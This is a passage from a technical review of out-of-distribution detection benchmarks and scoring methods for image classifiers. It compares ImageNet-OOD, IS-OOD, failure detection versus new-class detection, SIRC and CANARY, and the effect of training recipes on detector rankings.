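Yang and colleagues wanted a test set with clean labels and images from the same source as the training images. SSB-hard has labelling errors and NINCO's images come from a different source, so they built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K by removing classes in several steps.

They began by removing the 1,000 training classes and every category above or below them in WordNet. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it is above the training class "ice cream". They then removed everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday groupings there and the links between the two are unreliable. Cattle are herbivores, for instance, but WordNet doesn't place them below "herbivore".

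That left 5,074 candidates. Checking each against every training class would have taken about five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues looked only at "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a training class. The sisters of "microwave" include "food processor", "coffee maker" and "oven". This cut the work to 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs. From these they picked 1,000 classes that they could tell apart from the training classes in example photographs. "Viola" would fail this test, since hardly anyone can tell a viola from a violin without seeing them side by side.

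The next filter dealt with cases like the dog-and-vehicle classifier, which may have learned "animal" instead of "dog". For each training class, they found the broadest WordNet category that contained it but no other training class, and dropped candidates inside that category. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 remaining images closest to ImageNet-1K's validation images in a ResNet-50's feature space. They removed "Aqualung", for example, because nearly all of its photographs show a scuba diver, which is a training class.

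The selection took 20 hours and the final review took 6. The result is 31,807 images in 637 classes, or almost 50 per class. If every surviving class started with 50 images, the review removed only 43 images from them. Most of the human effort therefore went into choosing classes, and some contamination probably remains. For instance, the classes include "bird feeder" and "fishbowl", whose images may show garden birds or goldfish that belong to ImageNet-1K classes.

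### Nine detectors on ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues tested MSP and eight other detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K: ResNets, DenseNets, Wide ResNets, RegNets and ResNeXts. One of the detectors, Max-Cosine, scores an image by the largest cosine similarity between its feature vector and any class's weight vector, so the score depends on the feature vector's direction but not its length.

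The comparison set is OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from outside the ImageNet family. The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 networks, with the gain or loss against MSP in points:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Against MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Against MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | | 79.8 | |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | +3.3 | 80.5 | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6 | +3.0 | 79.9 | +0.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | +1.2 | 80.7 | +0.9 |
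| ViM | 88.9 | +4.3 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ASH | 90.1 | +5.5 | 79.5 | −0.3 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | −1.9 | 63.4 | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | −8.6 | 64.8 | −15.0 |
| kNN | 76.0 | −8.6 | 59.3 | −20.5 |

The three detectors with the largest gains on OpenImage-O keep almost none of those gains on ImageNet-OOD. The paper's text gives the best gain as 0.7 points, but its table shows Max-Cosine ahead by 0.9. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, but Max-Cosine's lead counts slightly against the theory that softmax loses vital information about magnitude, because Max-Cosine also discards the length of the features.

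An appendix adds three more detectors on a single ResNet-50, where MSP scores 79.2%. ODIN without its input perturbation, which is just MSP with a softmax temperature of 1,000, scores 80.4%. This 1.2-point gain is the paper's largest on ImageNet-OOD. Adding the perturbation lowers the score to 80.1%, and GradNorm scores 73.8%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the smaller covariate shift. To see what the newer detectors respond to, they looked at the images on which detectors disagree most. ViM tends to give low scores to pictures that look like textures, and ASH to pictures with text in them. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both. This explanation is plausible, but for each detector it rests on only the dozen images per dataset with the largest disagreement.

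The gains could also shrink because ImageNet-OOD's classes are closer in meaning to the training classes, even with the style held fixed. They are sister classes of the training classes, which makes them closer than a general collection of photographs would be. Comparing OpenImage-O with ImageNet-OOD changes both style and closeness in meaning, so it can't show which explanation is right. The birds, cars and aircraft in SSB don't settle it either, because those classes are also very close in meaning. DomainNet is more helpful, since its classes cover a wide range of subjects and ODIN still did worse than MSP on them.

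### How detectors react to drawings and blur

Another test of the explanation changes the style of the familiar images instead. Yang and colleagues used sketches of all 1,000 training classes as the familiar images and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar ones. A detector of new classes should score the sketches as more familiar. MSP's AUROC was 46.4%, slightly worse than guessing, and every other detector did worse: 41.8% for ASH, 41.0% for the maximum logit, 31.8% for ViM and 26.3% for kNN. This means kNN scored a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one about three times out of four.

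Classifiers misclassify many sketches, and a low score for a misclassified sketch is arguably acceptable. A second analysis avoids this problem by counting only images that the classifier gets right. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured how many correctly classified images it also rejected. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R of cartoons, origami, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 training classes.

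| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| kNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The paper's most convincing evidence that the newer detectors respond to style is that the maximum logit rejects 17 points more of the correctly classified renditions than MSP does, although the two are nearly tied on ordinary photographs. MSP is also affected, as it rejects more than half of the corrupted images that the classifier identified correctly.

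Yang and colleagues also tried to compare the two shifts at equal strength. They measured visual distance with a network trained without labels on a different photograph collection, so that the measure didn't depend on the classifier. For each image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, they found the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by this distance, calculated each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a straight line through each dataset's groups.

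With energy, the line for ImageNet-R starts at an AUROC of 85.0% to 87.4%, and the line for ImageNet-OOD starts at 75.5% to 77.9% (95% confidence intervals). Energy therefore flags renditions of known classes more easily than photographs of new classes, even when both are equally far from the training images. ViM and ReAct show the same gap, but with MSP the two intervals overlap.

The result depends on whether the distance measure is fair to both datasets. If the network that measures distance is more sensitive to content than to style, a drawing can count as "close" even when it looks very different in ways that matter to the classifier. The starting points of the lines are also extrapolations to a distance of zero, where there are no images. Overlapping intervals don't show that MSP performs the same on both datasets, since the test may have missed a difference. But the distances were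 the same for MSP and the other detectors, so an unfair measure can't easily explain why their results differ.

In one example from the paper, a ResNet-50 recognises a photograph of an ostrich with confidence near 100%, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rank it above 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. On a zoomed-in version, the classifier still answers "ostrich" with 98% confidence, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. But energy now ranks the photograph above only 83.7% of them, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. This shows that the scores can drop sharply even when the classifier's answer doesn't change. However, this is a single example, presumably chosen because it illustrates the point well. Applying the same zoom to a few thousand photographs would have shown how often this happens.

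The last check uses networks with random weights, which have learned no classes, so any detector should score around 50%. But on five random ResNet-50s, seven common detectors ranked heavily blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. They also tended to rank ImageNet-R images as familiar. Yang and colleagues found much the same with DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, except for ViM on DenseNet.

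They read this as a failure of the detectors. The result shows that simple image statistics can move the scores without any learning, but it can't explain how trained networks behave, because random networks make ImageNet-R look familiar while trained ones make it look new. The check is more useful as a test of the dataset. ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50% on the random networks, so it apparently differs little from ImageNet-1K in the simple statistics that shift the scores on the other datasets.

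### Limits of the ImageNet-OOD results

The rule against organisms makes the test unbalanced. The new classes are overwhelmingly tools, furniture, vehicles and food, although a few people and plants remain, such as "astronaut", "nurse", "pumpkin" and "mulberry". About 400 of ImageNet-1K's classes, by contrast, are animals. The test therefore requires a detector to tell a spaniel from a staple gun, but not to recognise an unknown mammal, as the flying fox example did.

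Yang and colleagues also did not test transformers or relative Mahalanobis, the detector that had the widest near-OOD lead over MSP in OpenOOD when used on a ViT. Their finding of "less than 1%" applies to convolutional networks and to detectors published up to about 2023.

The very low scores are suspect. ReAct's 63.4% is 16 points below MSP, although in OpenOOD it beat MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD with a ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues took the detectors' settings from the original papers' ImageNet experiments and applied them to all 13 networks. ReAct caps activations, and a cap that suits one network can remove most of the signal from another with larger activations. A few such failures would pull down the average. ReAct's loss on OpenImage-O is consistent with this explanation, as are the SSB experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which adding ReAct to the maximum logit or energy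 changed the AUROC by at most 0.06 points on any set of new classes. ReAct may well be useless for recognising new classes, but it is unlikely to be as harmful as the table suggests.

Energy, the maximum logit and Max-Cosine have no settings, so settings can't explain their results. Energy's gain falls from 3.0 points to 0.1 and the maximum logit's from 3.3 to 0.7, and these are the most trustworthy figures. An average over the 13 networks can't show whether such small leads hold on most of them or come from a few.

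### Grading both shifts with IS-OOD

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that there is no clear boundary between images that count as OOD and those that don't. For example, it is unclear whether an African bush elephant is new to a classifier trained to recognise African elephants. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, therefore grades how far each image has shifted in content and in style, instead of labelling it as OOD or not.

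The grading uses CLIP, which turns pictures and text into vectors f in a shared space. Long and colleagues look for a rotation W of that space such that

f · W = (f_sem, f_cov)

where the first half of the rotated vector carries the content and the second half the style. They learn W from text alone, because text is easy to edit. Each training step compares a caption such as "a photo of a dog" with one that changes only the object and one that changes only the style. The training pushes the content halves apart in the first case and the style halves apart in the second. Since CLIP places pictures and captions in the same space, the same W then works on images. An image's semantic shift is the distance from its content half to the tenth-closest ImageNet-1K image, and its covariate shift is the same distance for the style half.

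The separation of content from style works fairly well. CLIP classifies 67.5% of ImageNet-1K images correctly using only the content half of the vector, compared with 70.1% using the full vector. Using only the style half, it classifies 7.3% correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so the measure of style still contains some information about class.

Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each shift and ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50. They also generated a synthetic set, Syn-IS, with 51 styles ranging from film noir to papercut, because ImageNet-21K has little variety of style. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, for each step up in one kind of shift:

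| Detector | ImageNet-21K, content | ImageNet-21K, style | Syn-IS, content | Syn-IS, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| kNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

On real images, content matters most for every detector in the table, and a larger style shift makes detection slightly worse. ImageNet-OOD concludes instead that detectors respond more to style than to new classes. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because ImageNet-21K consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so even its highest level of style shift is mild compared with a tattoo or a piece of origami. In Syn-IS, where the styles become extreme, four of the five alternatives to MSP in the table detect the images more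 easily as the style shift grows, and all four react more strongly than MSP does. For Mahalanobis, a step in style has a larger effect than a step in content. This agrees with the ImageNet-R results.

The content and style columns are not directly comparable, because a step in one has no natural equivalent in the other. Comparing detectors within a column is safer. On real photographs, ASH and ODIN respond to content about as strongly as MSP, and only kNN responds clearly more. A stronger response is not the same as higher accuracy, since a detector's AUROC can rise steeply and still remain below MSP's at every level. kNN may also have an advantage because the test, like kNN itself, relies on distances to nearby training images.

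The levels of style and content shift aren't independent either. Of the 43,793 images with the highest style shift, 38,703 also have the highest content shift, and some combinations are too rare to test. Syn-IS fills these gaps with 5,000 generated images per combination, but Long and colleagues suspect that detectors can partly distinguish generated images from real ones, whatever they show.

### The case for scores that use magnitude

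Wang and colleagues conclude that the maximum logit and energy are the most reliable scores across their tests. Their measurements agree rather well with those behind the ImageNet-OOD finding, and the conclusions seem opposed mostly because the two groups define success differently. In the large-scale tests, the maximum logit ties with MSP on new classes, as the SSB table showed. Its overall lead comes from ImageNet-C, where it gains 3.3 points, and ImageNet-R, where it gains 6.2. Wang and colleagues count flagging a corrupted or redrawn image as correct, reasoning that a classifier often fails on such images and should give a warning, while Yang and colleagues count this as a false alarm.

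Results on small images conflict. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on some of the classes in CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet and tested them on classes left out of training. These came from the same dataset in two tests and from CIFAR-100 in the other two. Averaged over five runs, the maximum logit beat MSP on all four tests, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, and energy did about as well as the maximum logit. Image style changes very little in these tests, so it probably doesn't explain the gain. But the gain is modest and doesn't appear in every small-image test. In OpenOOD, the maximum logit was half a point behind MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD group.

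They also examined where in the network the two shifts appear. In a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, photographs of the other six classes produced nearly the same peak activations as familiar images in the early layers, and differed only in the later ones. House numbers from SVHN already differed in the first layers, which respond to edges and texture, but in some cases became harder to distinguish from familiar images in later layers. A detector that reads early layers would therefore detect a change of source more readily than a new class, which may partly explain why the all-layer Mahalanobis detector did so badly on DomainNet's photographs.

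Wang and colleagues offer one measure that doesn't reward a detector merely for rejecting images in a new style. At each threshold, an image counts as handled correctly if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, or if the detector rejects it and the classifier would have been wrong. The average over all thresholds is 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy.

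## Detecting new classes versus detecting the classifier's mistakes

Wang and colleagues' measure rewards a detector for rejecting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, whereas new-class detection counts those rejections as errors. If a classifier labels a husky "malamute", for example, a detector of failures should flag the image and a detector of new classes should accept it. The two goals agree on everything else:

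| Image | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar class, right answer | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar class, wrong answer | Accept | Flag |
| New class | Flag | Flag |

The middle row is enough to change which detector comes out ahead.

### The case for each goal

A wrong answer harms a user who acts on it, whatever caused the error. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that most papers on OOD detection give catching failures as their purpose. The same papers then test whether a detector can tell familiar data from unfamiliar data, regardless of whether the classifier was right. Such a test does not penalise a detector for accepting the mislabelled husky.

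A classifier with 76% accuracy gets 24 of every 100 familiar images wrong, so these mistakes outnumber the new-class images unless new classes make up more than about 19% of all inputs.

Failure detection also offers a way to resolve the dispute over changes of style. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) found that an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 36.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, while a version trained with CLIP correctly classified 60.6%. Accepting all of these images would therefore let through many errors, but rejecting them all would discard many correct predictions. Averly and Chao propose accepting the images that the classifier in use gets right and flagging the rest.

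Detecting new classes matters for different uses, and Yang and colleagues mention data collection and continual learning, in which a system adds new categories over time. For example, a museum that sorts insect photographs might want to find species its classifier doesn't know. If the detector flags a common beetle that the classifier has misnamed, a specialist spends time on a photograph that doesn't help with that search. The museum would also fix the two problems differently, by training the classifier better on the beetle's existing class or by adding a class for the unknown species.

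New-class detection also has a more stable target. The same images count as new for every classifier with the same classes, while the set of mistakes changes from one classifier to the next. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method which alters the classifier can profit from this: if it lowers accuracy by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, its AUROC for failure detection may rise. (Post-hoc detectors don't change the classifier, so they all face the same mistakes.)

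*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) combines both goals in one measure. It assigns a penalty of β to each accepted mistake on a familiar class and 1 − β to each accepted new-class image, then averages the penalties over everything the detector accepts. With β = 0, only accepted new-class images count. With β = 0.5, both kinds of error count equally. Xia and Bouganis found that the ranking of detectors depends on β, which an engineer can choose, and on how many new-class images turn up, which an engineer has little control over.

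### How detectors compare at catching failures

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research communities that had rarely tested their methods against one another's. They included softmax confidence, the entropy of the probabilities, scores averaged over many copies of the network with random units removed, and methods that train an extra confidence output. They tested these on ordinary images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes. The new classes came from other datasets in some tests and from holding out 40% of the training classes in others.

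MSP, the oldest score in the comparison, was the best method overall. But that result covers many kinds of failure, so it doesn't show that MSP is best at recognising new classes. Jaeger and colleagues also removed misclassified ID images from the new-class tests, so that flagging them would neither help nor hurt a detector's results.

Averly and Chao tested MSP, the maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm on several ImageNet classifiers, evaluating new classes and the classifier's mistakes separately. For every classifier, MSP had the lowest rate of wrong acceptances on misclassified familiar images. No method was clearly best across eight sets of new classes. MSP tended to fall behind with the more accurate classifiers, but did best with the CLIP-trained ResNet-50.

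Part of MSP's deficit on new classes comes from the usual threshold, which is set to accept 95% of all ID images, including those the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier gets 7,600 of 10,000 ID images right, the detector must accept 9,500 images and therefore at least 1,900 of the 2,400 mistakes. MSP gives mistakes low scores, so accepting them requires a low threshold, which also accepts more new-class images.

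Averly and Chao also tried setting the threshold using only correctly classified images, so that 95% of them were accepted. On ResNet-50, all five detectors then accepted fewer new-class images. MSP improved the most and matched the more advanced detectors. This comparison is somewhat unclear because Bitterwolf and colleagues found many objects from the known classes in three of the eight test sets (SSB-easy, SSB-hard and ImageNet-O).

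The newest study has the most detectors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared MSP with 18 other existing post-hoc scores at catching mistakes on corrupted photographs, on ImageNet-R, and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find unusually hard. There were no new classes. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the scores on three networks:

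| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| GEN | 79.9 | 81.5 | 80.3 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 50.4 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| ASH | 65.7 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| kNN | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |

Only one of the 18 alternatives beat MSP on any of these networks, by 0.02 points. GEN, which improved on MSP with all three networks in the near-OOD tests, trails MSP here by 3 to 5 points. Relative Mahalanobis had a near-OOD lead of 6.5 points on a ViT-B/16 but is no better than chance at catching mistakes on the ViT-B/16 tested here, although the two studies may have used differently trained versions of the network. A detector that is good at recognising new classes can therefore be useless for catching the classifier's mistakes.

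### Why the maximum logit loses its lead

Yang and colleagues measured both tasks with the same images, so their figures show the reversal most clearly. The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 networks, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD as the new classes:

| Detector | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 84.1 |
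| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 81.0 |

The maximum logit is 0.7 points better than MSP at new-class detection but 2.8 points worse at failure detection. With OpenImage-O as the new classes, even ASH's 5.5-point lead over MSP at new-class detection becomes a 1.7-point deficit at failure detection.

The reversal occurs even though both tasks require the detector to flag the same new-class images. Yang and colleagues explain it by ranking all the images by each score and comparing where each kind falls. ImageNet-OOD images rank nearly the same under both scores. Correctly classified ImageNet-1K images rank slightly higher under MSP. Misclassified ones rank clearly higher, and so as more familiar, under the maximum logit.

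This may follow from the formulas. A classifier that mistakes a husky for a malamute often gives both classes high logits, and the second high logit lowers MSP but not the maximum logit.

The new-class images do move slightly when the AUROC for new classes rises, because that AUROC depends entirely on their average position in the list. In a list of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K and the 31,807 images of ImageNet-OOD, a gain of 0.7 points moves the average new-class image down by about 350 places, which is too small a shift to notice in a chart. It is more useful to ask which familiar images moved above the new ones.

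### Splitting the AUROC by correctness

Let a be the classifier's accuracy on ID images. A random ID image is correctly classified with probability a, so

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct vs OOD) + (1 − a) · AUROC(incorrect vs OOD)

Yang and colleagues report both parts for ImageNet-OOD, along with how well each score separates correct from incorrect images:

| Comparison | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
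|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ID vs new class | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Incorrect ID vs new class | 54.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Correct ID vs incorrect ID | 86.4 | 77.7 | 76.2 |

At 76% accuracy, the formula gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for the maximum logit, close to the averages over the 13 networks. Compared with MSP, the maximum logit gains 1.7 points from the misclassified images and loses 0.5 from the correctly classified ones, so all of its advantage comes from the classifier's mistakes. If the figures in the table also held for a more accurate classifier, the advantage would vanish at about 92% accuracy, because there would be too few mistakes to outweigh the loss on correctly classified images.

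The same breakdown explains the result on failures. A classifier with 76% accuracy misclassifies 12,000 of the 50,000 validation images. A failure detector should flag these mistakes and the 31,807 new-class images, so the mistakes make up about 27% of what it should flag. Weighting the last row (mistakes) by 27% and the first row (new classes) by 73% gives 86.8% for MSP and 83.9% for the maximum logit. About 2.4 points of MSP's lead come from the mistakes and only 0.4 from the new classes. Jaeger and colleagues recommend removing misclassified ID images from new-class tests, which leaves only the first row, where MSP leads by 0.6 points.

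Xia and Bouganis had found much the same thing a year earlier with the energy score. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used the iNaturalist plants as new classes. Energy beat MSP at OOD detection, but it was no better at separating the plants from correctly classified images. Its gain came from giving the classifier's mistakes scores closer to those of its correct answers.

Krumpl and colleagues give similar figures for detectors that work quite differently. GRAM, one of their 21 detectors, compares statistics of the activations in many layers with those of the training images. The averages below cover 56 versions of ResNet-50, and the last column applies the formula at 76% accuracy:

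| Detector | Correct vs OOD | Incorrect vs OOD | Correct vs incorrect | Total at 76% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 | 85.2 |
| kNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 | 87.9 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 | 89.7 |

For MSP, the sum is 0.76 × 90.72 + 0.24 × 67.70, or 85.2%. MSP has the best score of the three on correctly classified images but the worst total. GRAM's scores are the same for right and wrong answers, so it is useless for catching ordinary mistakes but does no worse on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones.

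These averages include near-OOD sets as well as far-OOD sets, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images, so the totals illustrate the arithmetic but don't estimate how well kNN or GRAM recognises new classes. On ImageNet-OOD, kNN's AUROC was only 59.3%.

### Who benefits from such a gain

Yang and colleagues rightly describe the maximum logit's behaviour as the opposite of what one wants for catching failures, but it suits new-class detection. If a classifier trained on huskies misidentifies one, the image still belongs to a known class, so a detector is right to accept it. Krumpl and colleagues likewise say that a robust detector should do well on both correctly and incorrectly classified ID images.

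The maximum logit therefore helps the museum looking for unknown species, because fewer familiar insects end up among the flagged photographs, but the gain is modest. Given one misclassified familiar image and one new-class image, MSP gives the new one the lower score about 55% of the time and the maximum logit does so about 62% of the time, so either score will flag many misclassified familiar insects along with the new species.

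Replacing MSP with the maximum logit makes errors harder to prevent. The maximum logit separates right answers from wrong ones almost 9 points less well than MSP, and it is no better at separating right answers from new classes. A hospital that made this change because of the maximum logit's new-class AUROC would let more wrong diagnoses through.

Even for new classes, which detector does better depends on the measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 has an FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD of 77.4% with MSP and 80.4% with the maximum logit, so MSP does better. The maximum logit's large gain is again on Textures, where its FPR95 is 54.4%, compared with 66.2% for MSP.

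An engineer can use a different score for each job. MSP could decide which answers to hold back, and a second score could then sort the held-back images into probable mistakes and probable new classes. The second score would need to be good at "incorrect vs OOD", and the maximum logit, at 62%, is too weak to help much.

### SIRC and other attempts to serve both goals

Xia and Bouganis tried to build a single score that detects more new classes without losing MSP's ability to detect mistakes. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), combines MSP or the entropy of the probabilities with a second score taken from the features. The second score is either the sum of the absolute feature values, as in GradNorm, or minus the length of ViM's residual. Both tend to be lower for unfamiliar images, though neither is much help in judging whether an answer is right.

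With MSP as the main score and the recommended settings, the formula simplifies to

SIRC(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) · [1 + exp(−(z + 3))]

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the second score lies above its average on ID images. For an ordinary image, z is near 0 and the bracket is about 1.05, so SIRC ranks images almost exactly as MSP does. The bracket grows quickly once z drops below −3, which is rare for familiar images.

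Suppose an image has an MSP of 95% and a z of −5. The bracket is about 8.4 and the score is −0.42, the same as for an ordinary image with an MSP of 60%. If the MSP is 99.99% instead, the image ranks with ordinary images at about 99.92%. SIRC can therefore lower the ranking of a strange image with a fairly high MSP, but it has little effect when the MSP is close to 100%. ViM's method of adding the two scores has no such limit, but Xia and Bouganis show that it loses much more of the separation between right and wrong answers.

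SIRC's settings come from ID images alone. In Xia and Bouganis's tests on several convolutional networks, SIRC consistently matched or beat MSP at the combined task, which none of the existing OOD detectors did. The unfamiliar images included medical scans, textures and random noise, so some of the improvement may come from the change of source. One set is a better test of new classes because it consists of other ImageNet-1K classes similar in meaning to the 200 training classes.

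SIRC did less well in Shin and Kim's tests, which covered mistakes under changes of style but no new classes. Across 385 combinations of network and test set, the version with ViM's residual matched or beat MSP's AUROC in 215, and at worst was 3.9 points below it. It did better on a measure that averages the error rate over all thresholds and corrects for accuracy, matching or beating MSP in 289.

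Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, also combines MSP with a feature score. This score measures how far an image's residual, which is similar to ViM's, lies from the residuals of training images of the predicted class. CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded MSP's in 379 of the 385 combinations and was never more than 0.02 points lower. Its average gains were only 0.1 to 0.9 points on the three networks in the table above, and nobody has yet shown that they extend to new classes.

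Other researchers are also trying to detect both new classes and mistakes with one method. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) derive one score from activations in several layers. They report that, on two networks, it beats existing methods at detecting mistakes, OOD inputs and deliberate attacks. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates both tasks together on OpenOOD and proposes SURE+, an improved classifier that combines recent advances from both fields.

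## How results change with the classifier

A detector can only use what the classifier has learned, so improving the classifier might help more than changing the score. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that networks which classify familiar images more accurately also tend to be better at recognising new classes. If this holds, a strong classifier with a simple score could match a weaker classifier with a complex one, and some reported gains over softmax confidence might come from a badly trained baseline.

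### Accuracy and new-class detection

Their first experiments used a small convolutional network and standard open-set tests. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they trained on six of the ten classes and held out the other four as unknown. For Tiny ImageNet, they trained on 20 classes and held out 180. They compared MSP with two versions of ARPL, a training method that learns reference points representing "not this class" and scores an image by its distance from them. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

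Pooling datasets probably inflates that figure. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are fairly easy to spot, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet, so the two measures would correlate even if every network were equally good. The ImageNet experiments avoid this problem because all the networks are tested on the same images. In those experiments, the correlation was 0.88 on the hard set of new classes and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both.

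Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. With unlimited data, the usual training loss leads to perfect calibration, so a network that generalises better should also be better calibrated. If low confidence signals a new class, better calibration should then improve detection. This last step is weak because calibration describes only predictions on familiar classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier could still give 99% confidence to every example of a new class, such as flying foxes.

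Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC is arithmetic, because MSP separates new classes much better from correctly classified images than from misclassified ones. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC is 86.9% for the first comparison and 54.7% for the second. At those values, raising accuracy by 5 points raises the overall AUROC by 1.6 points, even if the network responds to new classes exactly as before.

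Vaze and colleagues then improved the baseline by training for longer, with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images), a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, and by replacing MSP with the maximum logit. The improved baseline set a new record on four of the six standard open-set benchmarks. ARPL also improved with the same training changes, but the remaining difference between the two was negligible.

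This problem affects comparisons between training methods most, because each method produces its own classifier. Post-hoc detectors can be compared more fairly by using the same classifier for all of them, but which detector does best may still depend on the classifier chosen.

### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

The correlation on ImageNet came from networks that differed in size and architecture. Krumpl and colleagues held both fixed and varied only the training recipe. Their 56 classifiers are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K, and none was optimised for OOD detection. The recipes include many kinds of augmentation, self-supervised learning (which learns features without labels), modern training schedules, and adversarial training (which uses images altered to mislead the network). They ran 21 detectors on each classifier and retuned the detectors each time, so settings carried over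 from the standard ResNet-50 can't explain the failures.

Below the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the classifiers in this range had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.2% the correlation was −0.08, which is close to no relationship at all. "Rise then fall" is a fair description of the chart, but the scatter among accurate classifiers is more striking than the fall. The table shows some of them, with AUROC averaged over all 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets:

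| Training recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, attack strength 3 | 62.86 | 9.06 | 79.85 |
| Same series, attack strength 0 | 75.90 | 3.50 | 88.90 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 |
| timm D | 79.95 | 2.97 | 83.47 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 |

AugMix blends several distorted copies of one image, and mixup blends two different images. Classifiers trained with these methods have almost the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by 5.6 points. The TorchVision 2 training recipe, which combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and other techniques, gives the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest AUROC.

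Calibration doesn't explain the differences either, at least among networks that already classify well. Across all the classifiers, calibration error had a rank correlation of −0.17 with AUROC, and the adversarially trained networks accounted for nearly all of that correlation. Training with the timm D recipe produces good calibration but worse OOD detection than training with AugMix.

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its possible causes:

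| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Group of OOD test sets | 34.22% |
| Pairing of classifier and detector | 21.05% |
| Classifier alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Other combinations | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The pairing of detector and classifier accounts for three times as much of the variation in results as the detector alone. A detector that ranks first with one training recipe can therefore do badly with another, so a ranking from one classifier is of limited use in choosing a detector for the next.

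SCALE had the best mean rank over the 56 classifiers, at 5.15 out of 21, with GRAM at 6.54. MSP and temperature scaling were among the lower-ranked methods. These ranks pool all eight test sets, and only SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD, so a detector's lead could come entirely from the other six.

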